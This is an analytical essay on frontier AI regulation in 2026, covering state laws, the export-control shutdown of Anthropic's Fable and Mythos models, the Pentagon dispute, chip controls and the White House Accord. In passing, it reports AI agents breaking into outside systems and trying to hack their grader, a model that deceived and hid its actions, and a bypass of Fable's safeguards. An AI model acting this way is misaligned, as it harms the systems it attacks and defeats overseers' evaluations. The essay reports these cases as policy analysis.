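The case for relying on several overlapping laws is that they have similar requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting among the requirements common to the Californian, New York and European rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model at the state level. According to Latham & Watkins, a developer that already complies in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin.

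Other law firms emphasise the differences. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) criticises "another unique state standard", citing the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But different deadlines do not conflict, because a company that reports to every state within 72 hours satisfies them all. The main duties in these three laws do not conflict either, because a company can obey those in one law without breaking another.

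The laws could diverge later, since New York's new AI office can write additional rules and other states may pass their own versions. The states have tried to limit this. All three laws let regulators accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. A separate Illinois bill would let a developer meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so they accept some of the argument for uniform rules that companies make in Washington.

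Companies still prefer a single federal law. OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 and asked for a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported the bill because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

The federal government could weaken this floor. Congress could override the state laws, though Trahan's rewritten bill would leave the stricter ones in place. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an administration that disliked part of the law could try to weaken it through the terms of its AI contracts.

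Weak enforcement is a stronger objection to relying on state and European laws than conflicting duties are. A company can meet most of the state requirements by publishing documents, and state officials have little power to challenge an inadequate safety framework. The EU has more power to do so, but can use it only if its staff can work out what is wrong with a model. Hiring more specialists would help both state and EU regulators, and it would be easier than persuading Congress to pass a law.

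Macron made a different objection in early 2025, six months after the AI Act entered into force. He warned that if Europe left the leading companies to America and China, it might have the world's best regulations, but "we won't be regulating anything". This overstates the problem, because governments regulate imported cars and medicines, and the Brussels effect depends on foreign companies wanting European customers. His warning is more accurate for training and internal use, which mostly happen where European inspectors have no right to go.

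His objection also applies to the EU's strongest power, which is to ban a model. If the Commission does so, European businesses that rely on the model lose access while their foreign competitors keep it. The more useful the model, the more reluctant officials will be to ban it, and its developer knows this. A good European alternative would make the threat more credible, so building AI in Europe, as Macron advocates, would also help the EU regulate it.

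## Presidential power over models and chips

European officials may hesitate to ban a model that European businesses rely on, but American officials have forced two of the world's most capable models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier, and by that night the company had switched both off worldwide. The President did not need a vote in Congress, which had passed no law on frontier models. This is the best counterexample to the claim that divided governments cannot act on frontier AI.

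### From launch to shutdown

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending their own systems. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and nobody had objected. Demir (2026) cites a source who claimed that officials had even approved the release after testing.

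The timeline below combines *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Axios' account, and two Anthropic announcements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way past some of Fable's safeguards |
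| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos again |
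| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable for users worldwide |

In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The text of the order, however, applied only to foreigners.

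### How an export rule switched off a model for Americans

Export law normally applies to things that leave the country. The Export Administration Regulations also have a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in California, her employer has exported it to India.

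Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking American users too.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without consulting the public. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

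Parts of the legal basis were odd. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet his order also applied to Canadians and Britons. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

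Commerce could reply that users can copy much of what a model does by "distillation", asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the original code from it. Until now, being able to copy something through laborious work has not been enough to make sharing it a deemed export.

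Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export attorney, finds the government's case persuasive because officials who fear a dangerous export can sensibly stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after 18 days. Lawsuits usually take months, so they are a poor check on such a short order.

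### Was there an emergency?

David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, said Amazon had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave nobody access to the abilities that made Mythos unusual. It later reported that weaker models, including an older one of its own and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, could reproduce what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 100 American and allied experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

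This evidence favours Anthropic, but the company ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report. An American official told Axios that the government had done its own tests. Both the National Security Agency and CAISI, the federal testing office, rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. These accounts can both be true, because a strong safeguard may still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model. Outsiders can't judge whether that was the case here, because the government did not publish its evidence.

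The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. In the spring, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when asked, but *The Washington Post* reported that the episode had damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

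To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained an additional filter that stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff help during testing, and quick warnings about serious weaknesses in its safeguards.

### What the order did to allies

The order treated users in allied countries like users in hostile ones, whom Anthropic was already blocking. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously before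 that weekend, and that no alternative was ready.

The order did less immediate damage than people feared, since customers could still use Anthropic's older models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order also locked out foreign researchers whom American laboratories need. It adds that the EU was already used to waiting, having got Mythos about two months after the first American organisations.

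The order's longer-term effect is on bargaining, because it strengthened the argument for European models, which Lutnick would have no power over. A European hospital that builds its software around an American model now has to consider that Washington could cut off its access, perhaps over a dispute that has nothing to do with Europe.

### The quarrel over military use

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over how the armed forces could use Claude. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". According to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.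 On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label no administration had given an American business before.

Each side had a respectable argument. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, and a commander can't rely on software that may refuse a lawful order. But companies can usually refuse to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from another company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

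The designation went further than ending a contract, because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors could still use it for other customers, and other federal agencies could keep using it during the litigation, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

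Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She considered the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after the designation inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

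On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block tasks the military needed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude.

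All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably find grounds for designating any of them. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 13 October request for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

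Anthropic has kept its two restrictions despite the designation, but it obeyed the export order within hours, probably because the order threatened more of its business. The Pentagon is one customer, and investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion despite the dispute. The export order's ban on its best models threatened sales to all customers.

### Orders, reviews and emergency powers

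On 2 June, ten days before the Fable controls, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Among other things, it created a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. Like the December 2025 order on state AI laws, it instructed agencies but gave them no new legal power over companies. Commerce used export law soon afterwards, which suggests that the June order gave it no other way to stop a release.

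In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. By mid-September its terms were still unclear, according to NDTV (2026).

Companies have less freedom to refuse such a review than the word "voluntary" implies. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed without an export order, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration.

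The President also has emergency powers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950 he can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. For AI, he could use it to reserve computing power for testing or defence. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to remove Claude's restrictions, while also threatening to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both essential to national defence and a danger.

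The Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to stopping production, but it also lets the government collect information about an industry. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could revive the reporting requirement without a new vote in Congress as long as the Act stayed in force, and this would give officials some of the information they lacked in June.

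### Controlling the chips

Officials can also restrict the computing power that developers need. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking goods by serial number. By that standard, export controls suit chips much better than models, since the American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and each one must be physically shipped.

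Chip controls mostly slow foreign developers, and they work gradually because a company that already has chips can keep using them. They also depend on the government wanting to enforce them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds. This gave the government a financial reason to approve sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

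The licensing records became public only on 19 November 2026, when the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. By 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. The buyers had received none of them by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

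Supporters of the sales argue that the H200 is not Nvidia's newest design, and that Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to develop their own. This policy is coherent but hard to reconcile with the Fable order, under which the administration treated a Canadian accountant using Fable as a security risk. It made that decision a month after approving hundreds of thousands of powerful chips for Chinese companies.

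Even under strict limits on sales, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Commerce addressed this with its interim rule of 16 November. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The listing came about a year after that, whereas stopping Anthropic, an American company selling openly under its own name, took an afternoon.

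### Is this governing?

With the Fable order, officials did several things that opponents of regulation often say governments can't do. They acted less than two days after Jassy's call, against the wishes of one of the world's most valuable private companies, and the company obeyed. Over the next two weeks, CAISI and the National Security Agency examined Anthropic's repairs, rejected the first versions and obtained better ones. In Mann's terms, the order was despotic power, but checking the repairs took infrastructural power, which many people had assumed the government lacked.

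The order also influenced other developers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 that same month, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

But a licensing regime needs a standard, and nobody outside the administration knew what it was. While OpenAI's own model was on hold, the company did not know what Anthropic and the White House were discussing. A developer that wanted to comply could not tell how strong its safeguards had to be. A rule against any bypass would stop every model, because experts know of no way to make one completely resistant. Axios reported in July that officials and companies still had much to do on a framework for approving future models.

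The government also depended on luck for its information. It acted because Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, happened to test Fable and mention the result on a call about something else. At least five other companies then contacted officials. If tips like these routinely lead to shutdowns, companies will have a reason to report rivals' weaknesses and keep quiet about those of businesses they own. Researchers may also hesitate to tell officials about a minor flaw if doing so could lead to a worldwide ban.

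The order was also narrow, and did nothing about Kimi K2.7, even though Anthropic found that Kimi could reproduce Amazon's results. If those tests were right, a determined attacker lost very little on 12 June, but companies that had been using Mythos to repair their software had to do without it for at least two weeks.

#### Favourites and enemies

Many critics saw the order as punishment. Trump's officials had been attacking Anthropic for months, Hegseth celebrated the order publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Judge Lin later found that the Pentagon's designation was retaliation.

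The evidence about Fable itself is mixed. The administration also held back OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with Trump. The administration ended the controls after 18 days, when the agencies were satisfied with the repairs. Officials who wanted to ruin Anthropic could have waited until after its planned share sale. Bessent, whose conversation with Jassy set off the crisis, had earlier helped restore the company's relations with the White House.

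Without published reasons, nobody can rule out either explanation, which is a problem even if the officials acted honestly. Developers that believe the order was political will work on pleasing the President when the government needs them to work on safety. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". This deference may make them safer if the White House cares about safety, but it also discourages them from criticising the government or limiting what its soldiers and police can do with their models.

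Anthropic disputed the order, but in its statement that night it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. The FRONTIER Act would supply part of this by requiring written reasons for a suspension.

The executive can currently govern a single American product for a few weeks. To govern frontier AI with the same powers, it would have to find dangerous models without waiting for a tip and apply the same test to every developer, including those the President favors.

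### Taking the companies over

The most extreme use of state power would be to own or replace the developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people.

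If the government owned the developers, officials would not have to rely on Amazon to learn about the developers' models. A single national project could also slow down without losing customers to an American rival.

The President could not easily nationalise an AI company without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. At its June valuation, Anthropic alone would have cost about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. Its researchers could then resign, and security rules might exclude the many who are foreign nationals.

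Partial ownership is easier but achieves less. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and promised to vote with the company's board on most matters. A stake like that gives the state a share of the profits without much say in how the company operates. A similar stake in an AI developer would also give officials a financial reason to regulate it leniently.

Full ownership makes that conflict worse. From the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it neglected safety to promote growth, and in 1974 Congress split up the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned the country's only frontier developer would need a similar separation, and the regulator would have to be able to tell the President that his own model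 was too dangerous to use.

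## Voluntary commitments and the companies' offer to slow down

In September 2026 the White House chose to let the leading AI developers supervise themselves. On the 29th, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord does not mention slowing down, although Anthropic's chief executive had asked the whole industry to do so about two weeks earlier and several of his rivals had agreed with him.

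A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no penalty of its own if broken. It can still change what the company does, because a company that breaks its promise may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of officials.

A credible promise has terms precise enough for an outsider to tell when the company has broken them. An outsider can easily check a promise to give outside testers every new model for 30 days before release, but not a promise to take safety seriously. The testers also need enough access to check, and the company must have more to lose by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

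A developer is also more likely to keep a promise if its competitors make the same one. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales because customers would move to a rival's newer model. If the rival also waits a month, most of those customers will stay.

American officials apply similar tests when they negotiate security agreements with companies that receive foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former negotiator explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

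### What the companies signed

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which describes "four layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates for putting the layers in place, according to CNA (2026).

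| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
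| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The deadlines improve on the Accord, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Oddly, though, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. The companies also write those standards themselves.

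The former negotiator complains that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, wording so weak that nothing they do could break the promise. This is slightly unfair, because at the end of the text the companies also say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

Other descriptions make the Accord sound stronger than it is. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle if they saw something going wrong. In the Accord's text, the companies promise only an "external auditor or evaluator", with no provision for placing that person inside the company or for reports to anyone except the board.

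National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

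These gaps matter most for the audits. As in Illinois, the auditor must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended" but need not judge whether they are strong enough. The Accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or cancel its release.

### What a broken promise could cost

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, could also give it some legal force. The FTC can act against a business practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect which product they choose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022).

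Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees the FTC as the main way to enforce the Accord. He explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the FTC can treat a company as deceptive if it breaks a public commitment. The law firm Kelley Drye made the same argument about an earlier set of White House pledges in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), citing many cases in which the FTC had pursued companies for falsely claiming to follow voluntary privacy schemes.

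The FTC could easily pursue a company that announced an independent auditor and never hired one, but it would have a much harder time pursuing a company that hired a lenient auditor, because that company would have done roughly what it promised. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing a model to handle its clients' accounts might ask about audits, but a student choosing a chatbot has probably never heard of the Accord.

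Even if the FTC won, a first offence would probably cost the company little. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from seeking money from first-time violators directly in federal court. The FTC can still ask a court to halt the practice, but to get money for a broken promise of this kind, it usually has to prove its case in its own administrative proceedings and issue an order, which the company can appeal. If the company then breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which were capped at $46,517 per violation in 2022. Facebook's $5 billion penalty, the best-known example of the FTC's power, was for breaking an earlier order.

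The FTC's power to collect information may be more useful. The agency can order a company to answer written questions about its conduct even if it does not suspect a violation, and it can publish parts of the answers (FTC, 2025). It could ask every signatory what its auditor examined and found. Without a new law, this would provide some of the outside checking that the Accord lacks.

The FTC confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies the day after the signing, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House task force that is putting the Accord into practice, so he might have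 to declare a failure in a project he is helping to run.

State attorneys general don't have to wait for him, since their states have similar consumer laws. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Those lawsuits are about harm to young users, but a state could make a similar claim about a promised audit that never happened.

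### Should the companies police themselves?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the Accord because the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. He called it "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sanger agrees that a delay is likely. The companies also moved faster than Congress, which was still arguing over its own bills when they signed the Accord.

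National Law Review says that outside audits, which banks and healthcare companies already use, are less likely to become obsolete than a law that prescribed every safeguard. Mehta adds that the companies have their own reasons to be careful. Polls show that people distrust AI, which hurts sales, and many employees have seen unreleased models and are worried about them.

Critics doubt that these incentives are strong enough. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the Accord lets companies define safety themselves and sets no consequences for breaching it. Sanger points out that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation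 that would change the race between developers.

The developers were already monitoring their own models before the summer of 2026, and their agents still broke into other organisations' computers. Sanger notes that the companies discovered nearly all these cases afterwards. The Accord addresses this problem directly in a hacking clause that Infosecurity Magazine connects with incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But the first two layers mostly involve the companies doing better what they were already doing. The auditor and the board committee add more if the auditor is competent and the board listens.

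Speed is a good reason to start with a voluntary agreement, but it doesn't justify relying on one permanently. The signatories themselves wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", and Congress could do so while the companies carry them out.

### How companies kept their earlier promises

The Accord closely resembles the pledges that President Biden obtained in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later. The eight promises included testing models inside and outside the company, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting what the models could and couldn't do.

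*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) develops a detailed scoring scheme for the eight promises and applies it to the 16 companies' public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The scores measured public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But the scores showed that outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept one of their most important promises. The researchers recommended that companies publish how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

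Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks were to set out the level at which risks would be intolerable, and the companies agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Many of the companies did publish frameworks, although xAI had only a draft by the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 52%.

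Those criteria are demanding for a young industry, so the low percentages alone prove little. A more damaging gap is that most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was a major part of what they had promised in Seoul. Without such a threshold, a company can always decide that its latest model does not yet require a pause.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google maintained that it had kept them. The commitments were loose enough for each side to have an argument, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex.

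Companies can also withdraw a promise before it constrains them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its precautions were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic is one of the companies most concerned about safety, and Kaplan's frank admission explains why Amodei now wants rules that apply to everyone.

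This record suggests that companies usually keep promises to publish documents but are much less reliable about promises that could delay a product. The Accord's first deadlines are for documents, appointments and meetings, so the companies will probably meet most of them. The public will learn little from this about what the companies would do if an auditor found a serious fault in a model about to go on sale.

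### Amodei's request

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear of what would happen if a more capable group of agents behaved like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

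He had thought that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he means that companies would still train new models but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

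His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff, like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

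The first step matters to the other two because companies will not slow down for long if they suspect their rivals of cheating. An embedded evaluator would check whether a developer was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models themselves. An evaluator who sees a model only just before release cannot do most of this.

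Amodei takes the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors, like nuclear inspectors, do not need an invitation, so they have more power than an invited evaluator would. Even so, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

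Nautilus reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed and would also accept embedded evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down and has proposed a body to set standards for AI. Employees of AI companies petitioned for a slowdown, and Engadget reported that executives and employees had called several times for the government to intervene.

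Trump refused. He had already dismissed warnings about AI as a "HOAX". Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the Accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He sees AI as a race with China with one winner, and he argued that the United States had no reason to hold back while it was ahead.

Amodei (2026) responded by asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The first three resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act. The last two go further, because they would limit how fast a company could improve its models even if nobody had shown that a particular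 model was dangerous.

### What the companies have done since

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily, and it hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can change its mind, as it did with its safety policy in February.

OpenAI has given up more in public. In late September it stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception and covered up its own actions. Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". This was real restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product it had already paid to develop. But restraint would usually be harder, because few customers want a model that deceives them. Cancelling a popular and reliable model because it was too capable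 would be better evidence that OpenAI is willing to slow down.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have accepted the December timetable. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but neither step sets a common pace of development.

Amodei would still regard some of this as progress. He believes in a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

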